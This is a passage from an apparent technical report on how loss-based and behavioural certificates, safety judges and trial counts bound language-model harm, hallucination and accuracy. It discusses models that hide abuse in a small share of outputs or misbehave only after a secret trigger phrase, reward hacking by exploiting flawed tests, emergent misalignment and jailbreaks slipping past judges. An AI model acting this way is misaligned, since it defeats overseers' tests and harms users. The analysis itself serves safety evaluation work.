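| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.00002 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.0014 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.009 |

Even the value in the last row is only 0.013 bits per token. If Amber's documents averaged 500 tokens, changing LLaMA2-7B to write abuse in 99 documents out of 100 would raise its certificate from 4.28 to about 4.29 bits.

The combined model is still an ordinary next-token predictor. At each position it mixes the predictions of $Q$ and $R$, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the text so far. When $\eta$ is 1%, $Q$ has 99% of the weight at the start of a document. If $R$ makes the first few words a thousand times more likely than $Q$ does, the weight on $R$ rises from 1% to 91%, and the model will probably continue as $R$ would. If a person has written something that $R$ would hardly ever produce, the weight on $R$ quickly falls to almost nothing,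 and the predictions return to nearly those of $Q$.

The complexity penalty hardly changes either. $R$ could be the same network as $Q$, continuing a hidden opening sentence, so the file would grow only by that sentence and a few instructions. If $Q$ and $R$ both include prediction smoothing, the mixture has the same minimum probability for each token, so the range of the loss does not change.

This is possible because next-token loss directly penalizes a model only for failing to predict what people write. Output that people would not write raises the loss only by taking probability away from human text, and reducing that probability by 1% has little effect on its logarithm.

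With a loss range of 19 bits, a held-out loss test would need more than 600 billion documents to detect the 1% defect. Reading 300 documents generated by the model would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one.

### Prompts that the corpus does not contain

Contexts that never occur in the source of the text contribute nothing to the expected loss. A model could behave normally on all text from that source and arbitrarily after a phrase that never occurs there, without changing its expected loss. If the phrase instead occurs in one document in a million, the defect raises its expected loss by at most 0.000019 bits per token.

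Token-level certificates are even narrower, because they cover only the contexts in the data. Amber contains about 1.2 trillion contexts. If text has about 3 bits of unpredictability per token, there are roughly $2^{60}$, or $10^{18}$, plausible 20-token passages, about a million times the number of contexts in Amber. Most sensible prompts, even ones this short, are therefore absent from the corpus.

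Trained networks usually treat similar prompts in similar ways, so an unfamiliar prompt need not cause strange behaviour. But the proofs don't assume this regularity, and it can also mislead a model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The question is probably rare in training text, and some models answer it wrongly.

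### Facts that appear once

Unlike abuse, falsehoods can appear in a model's output even if its corpus contains none. Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove a lower limit on how often certain models hallucinate.

Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a rule. One example is who ate what for lunch, where, when and why, as reported in a social-media post. Arithmetic is different, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to new numbers.

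Suppose a corpus contains a million posts of this kind, and half of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in the corpus. The next post then has about a 50% chance of stating a new fact, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The estimate is the share of the sample that appeared exactly once, because when many facts have appeared only once, many others probably haven't appeared yet.

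A model whose probabilities match the source should therefore give about half of its probability to facts that were not in its training data. But it cannot distinguish these facts from false statements that were also absent, and the false statements vastly outnumber the facts. Almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods, so about half of the posts the model generates are false.

In the theorem, $n$ is the number of training documents and $\hat M$ is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once. With probability at least 99%,

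$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \hat M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{number of facts}}{\text{number of falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

For a million posts, the last term is 0.7 percentage points. If there are a billion possible falsehoods for every fact, the second-to-last term is negligible. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 49.3% of its posts.

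The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model is calibrated. Among statements that it generates with about the same probability, that probability should match how often they occur, on average, in the source text.
- The training documents are independent draws from an unchanging source. Each contains at most one fact, and none contains an error.
- There are many more possible falsehoods than facts.
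- After training, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. A weaker version of the theorem allows some differences.
- The model writes without a prompt.

Kalai and Vempala chose a simple setting to show that even perfect training data doesn't prevent hallucination. They acknowledge that real conditions could also lower the minimum hallucination rate, for example if seeing several facts in one document helps a model avoid errors.

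The calibration assumption concerns whole statements rather than individual words. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated word by word, but they rarely hallucinate because most of their output is gibberish. For modern models, measuring calibration over statements may be infeasible, since people can express the same fact in an enormous number of ways.

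No general proof could raise the lower bound on the hallucination rate much. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple algorithm that is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most $\hat M$. It would be useless as a language model, but it meets the theorem's conditions. The algorithm memorizes the facts in the training data, states a random one of them with probability $1-\hat M$, and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random.

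The theorem doesn't explain every hallucination. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, in catalogues, reference lists and authors' own pages, so $\hat M$ should be low for them. Yet early chatbots were well known for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that those models may have lacked the capacity to store so many titles.

### Recognizing falsehoods and avoiding them

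Kalai and colleagues extend the result to errors in general by comparing writing with the simpler task of deciding whether a given text is valid. In this task, half of the texts are valid and drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task by accepting the texts to which it gives a probability above a threshold.

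Let $E$ be the set of possible errors and $V$ the set of valid texts, and set the threshold at $1/|E|$. Let $A$ be the set of texts that the model accepts, $p(A)$ the probability that the source produces one of them and $q(A)$ the probability that the model does. The difference $\kappa = |q(A)-p(A)|$ measures miscalibration at this threshold. The result is

$$\text{rate of errors in writing} \;\ge\; 2\times(\text{classification error rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \kappa.$$

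The proof takes four steps:

1. Twice the classification error rate equals the probability of rejecting a valid text plus the share of errors that the classifier accepts.
2. The model gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$, so it writes accepted errors at least as often as the second share.
3. It writes rejected texts with a probability of at least $1-p(A)-\kappa$. The source produces only valid texts, so $1-p(A)$ is the probability of rejecting a valid text.
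4. The valid texts among the rejected ones each have a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for at most $|V|/|E|$. The remaining rejected texts are errors, and adding them to the accepted errors gives the result.

A calibrated model that can't tell true statements from false ones must write false ones if errors greatly outnumber valid texts. This explains why some mistakes are rare. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, large models seldom misspell words or leave brackets open because spelling and brackets follow patterns. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes one-off details, which cause unavoidable errors, from recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not.

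The 2025 paper also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". Each prompt has one correct answer chosen at random, and the training text gives either that answer or an abstention. Let $s$ be the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \kappa,$$

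where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to prompt $c$. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates. With 100 million examples and $s$ at 20%, a calibrated model gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%, because the third term is much larger.

Some errors are not caused by missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and counted correctly. The researchers attribute the first model's failure mainly to a poor fit between the model and the task. Real corpora also contain misconceptions, and the imitation argument applies to those as it does to abuse.

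### What this means for a certificate

The miscalibration $\kappa$ connects these theorems to loss. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to this factor has magnitude exactly $\kappa$ when the factor is 1. If $\kappa$ isn't zero, a small change to the factor in the right direction lowers the loss. Training that can make such a change should therefore leave $\kappa$ small.

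The best adjustment lowers the loss by at least $2\kappa^2$, so removing a miscalibration of 10 percentage points lowers it by at least 0.02 nats per text. Pinsker's inequality also limits $\kappa$, as it does any other difference in frequency. If the excess loss were 0.005 nats per text, $\kappa$ would be at most 5 percentage points.

A certificate that good would prove that the model hallucinates, provided the other assumptions hold and enough facts appear only once. Current certificates are too loose for this. Even if someone proved a floor of 3 bits, LLaMA2-7B's certificate would still allow $\kappa$ to be as high as 67 percentage points for single-token answers, and the theorem would imply nothing about birthdays unless $s$ exceeded 67%.

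High loss doesn't make a model truthful either. A model that gives every possible text the same probability has a $\kappa$ of zero and a very high loss, and nearly everything it writes is wrong.

Next-token training favours guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose the corpus always completes the phrase "her birthday is" with a date, and treat each date as one token. For a person it has never read about, a model does best by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 5.9 nats. If it instead gives the honest answer, "unknown", a probability of 99% and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, its loss rises by 4.6 nats to 10.5.

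This difference is very small when averaged over the corpus. If one token in 10,000 states a fact of this kind, the model that outputs "unknown" has a loss only 0.00046 nats per token higher than the one that guesses, so a developer couldn't tell from the two models' certificates which one makes up birthdays.

### Abstaining instead of guessing

Hallucination is not inevitable, according to these papers, although their titles might suggest it is. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated to ordinary text, and its next-token loss on such text would be very high.

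The theorems leave developers several options. They can add text in which people admit ignorance, since the prompt theorem counts only facts that the corpus states. If the training text answered every obscure question with "I don't know", $s$ would be zero and the limit would disappear. Developers can also let the model look facts up in a database while it writes, or change it after the initial training so that it is no longer optimized to match the corpus.

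The last option works only if it rewards abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. On those nine, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose telling the model in the prompt that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which is nine points when $t$ is 0.9. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is above $t$.

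A model that abstains from every difficult question is truthful but not very useful. Kalai and colleagues cite related theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

### Better conduct with a worse certificate

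Post-training is the stage at which developers turn a base model into an assistant, usually with example conversations and ratings of its answers. The LLaMA2-Chat models, which went through it, have worse certificates than the base models at every size and precision that Lotfi and colleagues tested. These are some of the values in bits per token:

| Model size | Base, 2 bits per weight | Chat, 2 bits per weight | Base, 4 bits per weight | Chat, 4 bits per weight |
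|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.28 | 4.54 | 4.49 | 4.83 |
| 13 billion | 4.52 | 4.77 | 4.96 | 5.27 |
| 70 billion | 6.14 | 6.40 | 7.33 | 7.68 |

The gaps of 0.25 to 0.35 bits between chat models and their base models have little to do with the complexity penalty, unlike the differences between model sizes. A chat model has as many weights as its base model, so at the same precision their files should be about the same size. The gaps must come mostly from the chat models' worse prediction of the web pages, papers and code in Amber.

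Post-training is meant to improve answers, but it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's certificate by 0.26 bits at the lower precision. That is about 9,000 times the increase that a hidden 1% of abusive documents could cause. Someone who screened models for safety by their certificates would therefore suspect the chat model and miss the sabotaged one.

Similarly, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala connect this loss of calibration with their theorem because post-training also reduced hallucinations. The GPT-4 data cover the answer letters A to D rather than whole statements, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not test the theorem.

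Post-training doesn't always remove what a model learned earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI in the corpus affects how well a model behaves. After two stages of post-training, models trained on corpora with extra text that portrays AI positively still behaved better on alignment tests than models that had only the post-training, with little loss of general ability. Training text can also make behaviour worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Hu and colleagues, who found that training on documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) made models more likely to do it.

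In both cases, text on one subject influenced behaviour in other situations, although a small amount of such text would barely affect the average loss.

Post-training can also go wrong in ways that developers don't expect. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. Some of the models then also gave malicious advice and expressed hostility towards humans when asked about subjects unrelated to code. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

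A certificate for the original model doesn't cover a fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning changes the weights. One could compute a new certificate, but its bound might be no worse. If a model wrote malicious text in one document out of five and was otherwise unchanged, the mixture argument would limit the increase in loss to 0.22 nats per document, or 0.0004 nats per token for 500-token documents. Real fine-tuning also changes a model's other predictions, so its loss on ordinary text could rise by more or even fall, but neither result would show whether the model had become malicious.

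### Using loss to build a filter

Next-token loss can still be useful for safety if one measures it on the right text. Suppose people have labelled a collection of documents as harmful or harmless, and a developer trains one model on each group. For a new text $x$, the developer compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log q_{\text{harmful}}(x) - \log q_{\text{harmless}}(x).$$

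A higher score means the text more closely resembles the harmful examples, and a filter could block any text that scores above a chosen threshold. If both models predicted their own kind of text perfectly, no other classifier would have a better trade-off between missed harm and false alarms.

On harmful text, the average score is the harmless model's loss minus the harmful model's loss. Small differences per token add up, which helps the developer. If the harmful model's loss is 0.1 nats per token lower, a harmful text of 100 tokens scores 10 nats on average. The same accumulation made the limits in the earlier guarantees for generated text useless.

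A certificate for the harmful model would cover only one of the two losses. The filter also depends on the harmless model predicting harmful text badly, which an upper limit on loss can't establish. Both models' average losses are easy to estimate on fresh labelled documents. But even a large difference between them doesn't show how many harmful texts the filter misses, because a few very high scores can make the average difference large even when the filter misses many texts.

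As with other tasks, counting the filter's mistakes on fresh examples is simpler. But if people wrote those examples, the filter may perform differently on the language model text it has to check.

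## Bounds on behaviour instead of next-token loss

The finite-hypothesis bound works for any score with a limited range, not just log loss. The score can therefore be 1 when a behavioural event occurs and 0 when it doesn't. This score needs no prediction smoothing, and its average is how often the event occurs, so there is no need to know the entropy floor. If the data points are prompts and the model writes the answers, the certificate also applies directly to generated text. This approach requires a way to judge whether each answer has the relevant property, and the certificate is only as meaningful as those judgements.

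### Turning random answers into a fixed function

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proved the first non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters trained this way. Each bound certifies a lower limit on the expected reward over new prompts and the model's random answers. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this is a lower limit on accuracy.

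A model's log loss on a given text is a fixed number, but its reward on a given prompt depends on which answer it happens to draw, and each candidate model draws from a different distribution. The proof handles this with the Gumbel-max trick, which separates the randomness from the model. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, let $\ell^{(v)}$ be the score (logit) that the model gives it and $\tau$ the temperature. One draws a noise value $\xi^{(v)} = -\log(-\log U)$, with $U$ uniform between 0 and 1, and picks the token

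$$\arg\max_v \left(\ell^{(v)}/\tau + \xi^{(v)}\right).$$

This gives every token exactly the probability it has under ordinary sampling. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 3/4 and tails 1/4. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 1.10, so tails is chosen only if its noise exceeds the noise for heads by more than 1.10. The difference between two such noise values follows a logistic distribution, so it exceeds 1.10 with probability 1/4.

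One can imagine drawing all the noise for an answer in advance, as a table with a row for each position and a column for each token. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise table and the model. The noise has the same distribution for every candidate model, so the usual weighted union bound applies. For $m$ training prompts, $n$ answers per prompt and a compressed file of $S$ bits, the result for a reward between 0 and 1 is

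$$R(h) \ge \hat R(h) - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{S\log 2 + 2\log S + \log(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the chance that the training prompts are easier for this model than new ones would be. The $1/\sqrt n$ accounts for luck in the sampled answers, and a developer can shrink it by sampling more of them. If the answers are sampled afresh after training, as they were in the experiments, this part doesn't need a union bound at all, because the fresh noise can't have influenced which model training chose.

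The argument extends to several rounds of interaction with a program whose responses are predictable, such as a database. It does not cover tools that change over time, such as live web services.

### An update smaller than a kilobyte

The file $S$ only has to describe how training changed the model. The original model counts as part of the decoder and costs nothing, as long as it doesn't depend on the training prompts. Even so, a standard fine-tuning update is too large. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained in stages, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with four billion parameters:

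1. They trained a "teacher" with an ordinary LoRA update of rank 64, using the verifiable rewards.
2. They trained a much more restricted "student" to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on answers that the student wrote itself.
3. They rounded the student's trainable numbers to five levels and compressed them.

The student uses a method called TinyLoRA. For each weight matrix, it keeps the 16 most important directions, described by fixed matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, and restricts the change to

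$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{16} v_i P_i\right)V^{\top},$$

where the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training sets only the 16 numbers $v_i$. With 249 matrices to adapt, the whole update has 3,984 numbers and compresses to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, which is less than a kilobyte.

The bound holds regardless of how the student was found, so the teacher can explore with a large update that isn't stored in the file. Without the teacher, the certified accuracy was 15 points lower on average. A standard LoRA update of rank 1 gave only vacuous bounds for the same model.

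The researchers estimated the average reward from 4,096 training prompts with 64 answers each, which adds a subsampling term to the bound. The formula and the published file sizes give these penalties at 95% confidence, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Domain | Training prompts | File (bits) | New prompts | Sampled answers | Subsampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
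| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The totals match the reported gap, with certified accuracy 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. (The paper gives the penalty for new prompts as 7 to 8 points in every domain except SQL. The formula gives this for mathematics, but for the other two domains only with the subsampling term included.) The certified values are also 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the original Qwen model. So, at the stated confidence, training produced an improvement that carries over to new prompts of the same kind.

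That improvement may come partly from learning the answer format. In the general-knowledge tests, an answer counts only if it is in a marked box and matches the reference exactly. In the SQL tests, the query must be between particular tags. A model that gave correct answers in the wrong format would score zero.

The certificate covers the student, not the teacher, which a developer would probably prefer to use. The student retains 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. In every domain except SQL, shrinking the update lowers accuracy by 6 to 11 points, in addition to the proof's penalty. A held-out test would avoid this loss. With 4,096 fresh prompts, less than 1% of the mathematics set, Hoeffding's inequality would certify the teacher's accuracy to within 1.9 points.

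The bound also assumes that the "free" part of the file doesn't depend on the data, which may be false. The datasets include public collections such as MMLU, and Qwen3.5 may have seen those questions during its original training. Zhu and colleagues don't report a check for this. Huang and colleagues left earlier Qwen models out of their mathematics comparison because of similar concerns. A smaller problem is that Zhu and colleagues tried ten settings for the number of rounding levels and reported the tightest bound. The file includes four bits for this choice, but the subsampling term assumes that the model was fixed before the subsample was drawn. If they used the same subsample for all ten settings, correcting for it would loosen the bound by about 0.6 points.

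Nobody has shown that the method works for much larger models. The size of the original model does not appear in the bound, so a larger model would not by itself increase the penalty. It is still unknown whether an update of a few thousand bits can capture what such a model learns through reinforcement learning.

### Certifying a prompt

A developer can also adapt a model without changing its weights, by searching for a prompt that works well. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) treats each possible prompt as a hypothesis and sets $P(h)$ to the probability that a language model gives to the prompt's text. Natural-sounding prompts therefore have a small penalty. The certificate limits the error rate of a fixed model with the chosen prompt.

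The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments were hate speech. A search program edited the prompt for 200 steps to minimize the certified error rather than the measured one. The final prompt was "Is this hate speech?" Its log-probability after a short handwritten description of the task was −17.4 nats, which is equivalent to about 25 bits. The error rate was 13.1% on the 160 comments used to evaluate the prompt and 11.2% on test data.

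When the search instead maximized accuracy, it produced a long definition of hate speech with a log-probability of −83.3 nats. This prompt had a lower training error (8.7%) but a higher test error (14.1%). Its certified limit was above 95% even when recalculated for 160 comments. The comparison involves one dataset and a few prompts, but it shows the kind of overfitting the penalty is meant to discourage.

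The bound they used has a useful form. With

$$B = \frac{\log 1/P(h) + \log(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m},$$

it states that

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{2\hat R(h)\,B} + 2B.$$

If the measured error is zero, the square root disappears and the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$.

The reported certificate for the best prompt is an error rate of 46.8% at 90% confidence, slightly better than tossing a coin. However, that value seems to result from adding $B$ in the last step instead of $2B$. The formula as printed gives 61%, which would be vacuous for a choice between two labels. The result can be rescued with the sharper inequality from which the formula follows,

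$$\hat R\log\frac{\hat R}{R} + (1-\hat R)\log\frac{1-\hat R}{1-R} \le B,$$

which gives a limit of about 37% with the same numbers. Even this is more than three times the test error, because 160 comments are very few.

### Certifying a model through a surrogate

The surrogate method of Bazinet and colleagues certifies an uncompressed model by adding a simpler model's certified error to the rate at which the two models disagree. The target model can be any size and trained on any data, because its complexity doesn't enter the bound. Besides GPT-2, the researchers tested the method on two image networks and on DistilBERT, another language model.

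Sample compression is an alternative to using a compressed file as the surrogate. The surrogate instead depends on only a few of the training examples, so anyone with those examples could rebuild it. For a surrogate that depends on 100 out of a million examples, the bound that Bazinet and colleagues use has a penalty of about 2.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The limit on the disagreement rate has its own chance of failure, so combining it with this bound, each at 95% confidence, gives a result at 90% confidence.

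This gives a certified bound on a classifier's error rate, which could help with a safety filter whose labels are expensive. But the bound is a sum that includes the surrogate's own bound, so it can't be lower than that, and a small, simple surrogate is unlikely to have an error rate near zero on a hard task.

### Certifying a safety judge

Developers increasingly use language models to check the outputs of other language models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies an upper bound on how often such a judge is wrong. Each data point pairs a prompt with a response from a fixed generator, and the judge labels the pair safe or unsafe. A second certificate bounds the judge's Brier risk, the average squared difference between its predicted probability and the correct label.

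They adapted each of five existing judges (Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters) to four labelled datasets. As in the reinforcement learning work, only the update counts towards the file size. Their most compact version, LoRA-GT, shares a TinyLoRA vector among all the adapted matrices of a layer and uses one scale for rounding across all layers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, using a single scale reduces the smallest update from 576 bits to 80, because scales had made up most of the file.

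| Dataset | Labelled examples | Certified error, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

The ranges cover the five judges. On BeaverTails the certificates are within about two points of the test error, and on Egida they are non-vacuous with only 792 examples. Every certificate for ordinary LoRA is vacuous, although the judges trained that way make fewer mistakes on all four datasets. Someone who chose a judge by its certificate would give up some accuracy, as with the certificates for next-token loss.

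Lamb and colleagues argue that their method suits small datasets because it doesn't require holding out any labelled examples. But in their own comparison, a bound based on held-out examples became tighter than theirs on the two smallest datasets once they held out about 10% of the training data, and on Aegis 1% was enough. The Egida experiment had 196 test examples, on which the smallest judge with ordinary LoRA had an error rate of 8.7%. Even after allowing for the choice among six configurations, these examples give an upper bound of about 16% on its error rate, less than half of the 36.7% certified for the same judge with LoRA-GT.

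The certificate bounds the average error over safe and unsafe responses together, so when harm is rare, a judge can satisfy it while missing every harmful response. If only 1% of a generator's responses are harmful, a judge that labels everything safe has an error rate of 1%, which is below the best BeaverTails-style certificate, 16.9%.

### The number of clean trials that rare harm requires

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model produces a certain kind of harmful output less than once in a million responses. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

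$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

To certify that the rate of harmful outputs is at most one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million trials with no harmful output. If one trial produces a harmful output, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total for the same conclusion, provided the plan allowed for one failure from the start. A service that answers 100 million requests a day could still produce 100 harmful outputs daily at the certified rate.

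The trials must use independently drawn prompts. Three million responses could also come from 46,875 prompts with 64 responses each, but whether a response is harmful may depend on the prompt. If one prompt in a million always triggers a harmful response, a test on 46,875 prompts has less than a 5% chance of including such a prompt.

An additive penalty makes certification at this level impractical. With a penalty of 7 to 8 percentage points, a model whose measured harm rate is zero still has a certified limit of 7% to 8%, or 70,000 to 80,000 harmful outputs per million. The penalty is the same however few failures occur. Because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of data points, reducing it from 7% to one in a million takes about five billion times as much data.

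Bounds that tighten near zero error require far less. The argument for the zero-failure rule also works with the weighted union bound. A model $h$ with a harm rate of $p$ passes $n$ trials with probability at most $e^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to $P(h)\,\delta$ gives, for every model with no failures,

$$p \le \frac{\log 1/P(h) + \log 1/\delta}{n}.$$

The following table gives the number of clean trials needed to certify a rate below one in a million at 95% confidence:

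| What the developer certifies | Additive penalty | Bound that tightens near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model, fresh prompts | 1.5 trillion | 3 million |
| 80-bit update, training prompts | 34 trillion | 67 million |
| 7,726-bit update, training prompts | 2.7 quadrillion | 5.4 billion |

If there were no failures on the mathematics update's 456,285 training prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.2%, compared with 7.7% under the additive formula. The improvement is large, but 1.2% is still a high rate for serious harm. If there were no failures on the same number of fresh prompts, the bound would be about one in 150,000.

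The improved bounds also help only when failures are very rare. Even the most accurate judges on BeaverTails err on about 14% of examples, and no inequality can certify an error rate far below the one observed.

Measuring something more informative than whether harm occurred may reduce the number of trials needed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt leads to a specified undesirable output, even if that output never appears. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of prompts, and the paper used this trend to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. This is a forecast rather than a certificate, because it assumes that the most dangerous unseen prompts follow the same pattern as the tested ones. A model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase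 would violate this assumption, and tests without the phrase would not reveal it.

### Prompts that change or come from an adversary

All these certificates assume that the prompts a model receives in use come from the same distribution as those in the sample. When harm is rare, even a small departure from that distribution can push its rate far above the certified limit. Suppose a model is certified to cause harm on at most one in a million ordinary prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 now comes from an attacker who always succeeds. The overall harm rate rises to about one in 10,000, a hundred times the certified limit.

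If no prompt becomes more than $c$ times as common as it was in the test, the harm rate can grow by at most a factor of $c$. A developer who wants a rate below one in a million after a tenfold shift could therefore certify a rate below one in ten million before it, using 30 million clean trials. $c$ has no limit for new kinds of prompts, because the test contained none of them.

Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four specialized models on the other three domains. Training never used the labelled questions from the new domain, so the calculation is an ordinary held-out test with no penalty for file size. Nine of the twelve certified accuracies were above the original model's accuracy. The mathematics model did best, with a certified accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's. But the SQL model's certified accuracy on mathematics was 4 points below the original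 model's, and the other three models all had certified accuracies under 13% on SQL. A reader could not have predicted from a certificate for one domain which of these transfers would work.

For a judge, the distribution depends on the model it monitors. Lamb and colleagues note that changing the generator, its system prompt or its decoding settings requires a new certificate. BeaverTails contains responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, so a certificate for that dataset doesn't cover a judge that monitors a current model. Updating the certificate requires labelled responses from the new model and one pass of the judge over them.

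The certificates in the table cover jailbreaks (attempts to make models ignore their safety training) drawn at random from the Egida collection. But an attacker can search for prompts on which the judge fails and reuse them, and an average error rate doesn't limit the error on a prompt chosen this way.

Sampling attacks lets a certificate cover a wider range of them. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, by Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), adds random prefixes, including mixtures of known jailbreaks, to sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. It then bounds the probability that a model's responses to a set are free of bias. More samples allow a tighter bound. If 50 samples show no bias, for instance, the rate of biased responses is below 5.8% at 95% confidence. The bound applies to prefixes drawn from the chosen distribution, and an attacker may find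 one outside it.

Madras and colleagues describe Prompt Risk Control, a method by Zollo and colleagues that uses held-out data to bound features of the loss distribution other than the average, such as the value that the loss stays below in 95% of cases. Such a bound would reveal a model that does well on average but badly on a tenth of its prompts. However, it doesn't limit the loss in the worst 5% of cases, and moving from 95% to 99.9999% would again require millions of trials.

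### When the score differs from the intended property

A certificate for a reward covers only what the checking program measures. Generated code can pass all its unit tests and still fail on inputs they don't include, and a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning. The certified expected reward would be correct in both cases. More data doesn't reduce this gap between reward and correctness. Training may even widen it, since a model that learns to exploit a flaw in the tests gets a higher reward and therefore a better certificate.

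For harm, the score usually comes from a judge, because nobody can read 3 million responses. The true harm rate is then at most the rate of flagged responses plus the rate at which the judge overlooks harm:

$$P(\text{harmful}) \le P(\text{flagged}) + P(\text{harmful and not flagged}).$$

The last term is at most the judge's overall error rate. If the certified error is 16.9%, the harm rate could be that high even if the judge never flagged anything. Lowering this bound to one in a million would require the judge to be almost perfect on millions of human-labelled responses, and the purpose of using a judge is to avoid that much labelling.

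It is much better to certify the judge's miss rate $\mu$, the share of harmful responses that it fails to flag. Since it flags the remaining share $1-\mu$, the probability that a response is both harmful and flagged is $(1-\mu)\,P(\text{harmful})$, and therefore

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{P(\text{harmful and flagged})}{1-\mu}.$$

The judge's mistakes now multiply the bound instead of adding to it. If the judge misses 16% of 1,000 fresh harmful examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts $\mu$ below 20% with 95% confidence. About 3.75 million trials with no harmful response among those flagged would then certify a harm rate below one in a million, with a combined confidence of 90%. People would have to read only the flagged responses, but a judge that raises false alarms on 10% of safe responses would flag about 375,000 of them.

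Lamb and colleagues don't report a certificate for the miss rate, but their theorem would apply to a sample of only harmful pairs. It is harder to ensure that the examples used to measure $\mu$ resemble the harmful responses the monitored model would write. If such responses are extremely rare, a developer has almost none to test the judge on and must use examples from other models or from people. The judge may recognize those examples easily and still miss the monitored model's harmful responses.

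The labels can also be wrong. Egida labels each example by the majority vote of five annotators, so the certificate bounds how often the judge disagrees with that vote. If the annotators all miss the same kind of harm, a judge that also misses it has a lower certified error than one that detects it.

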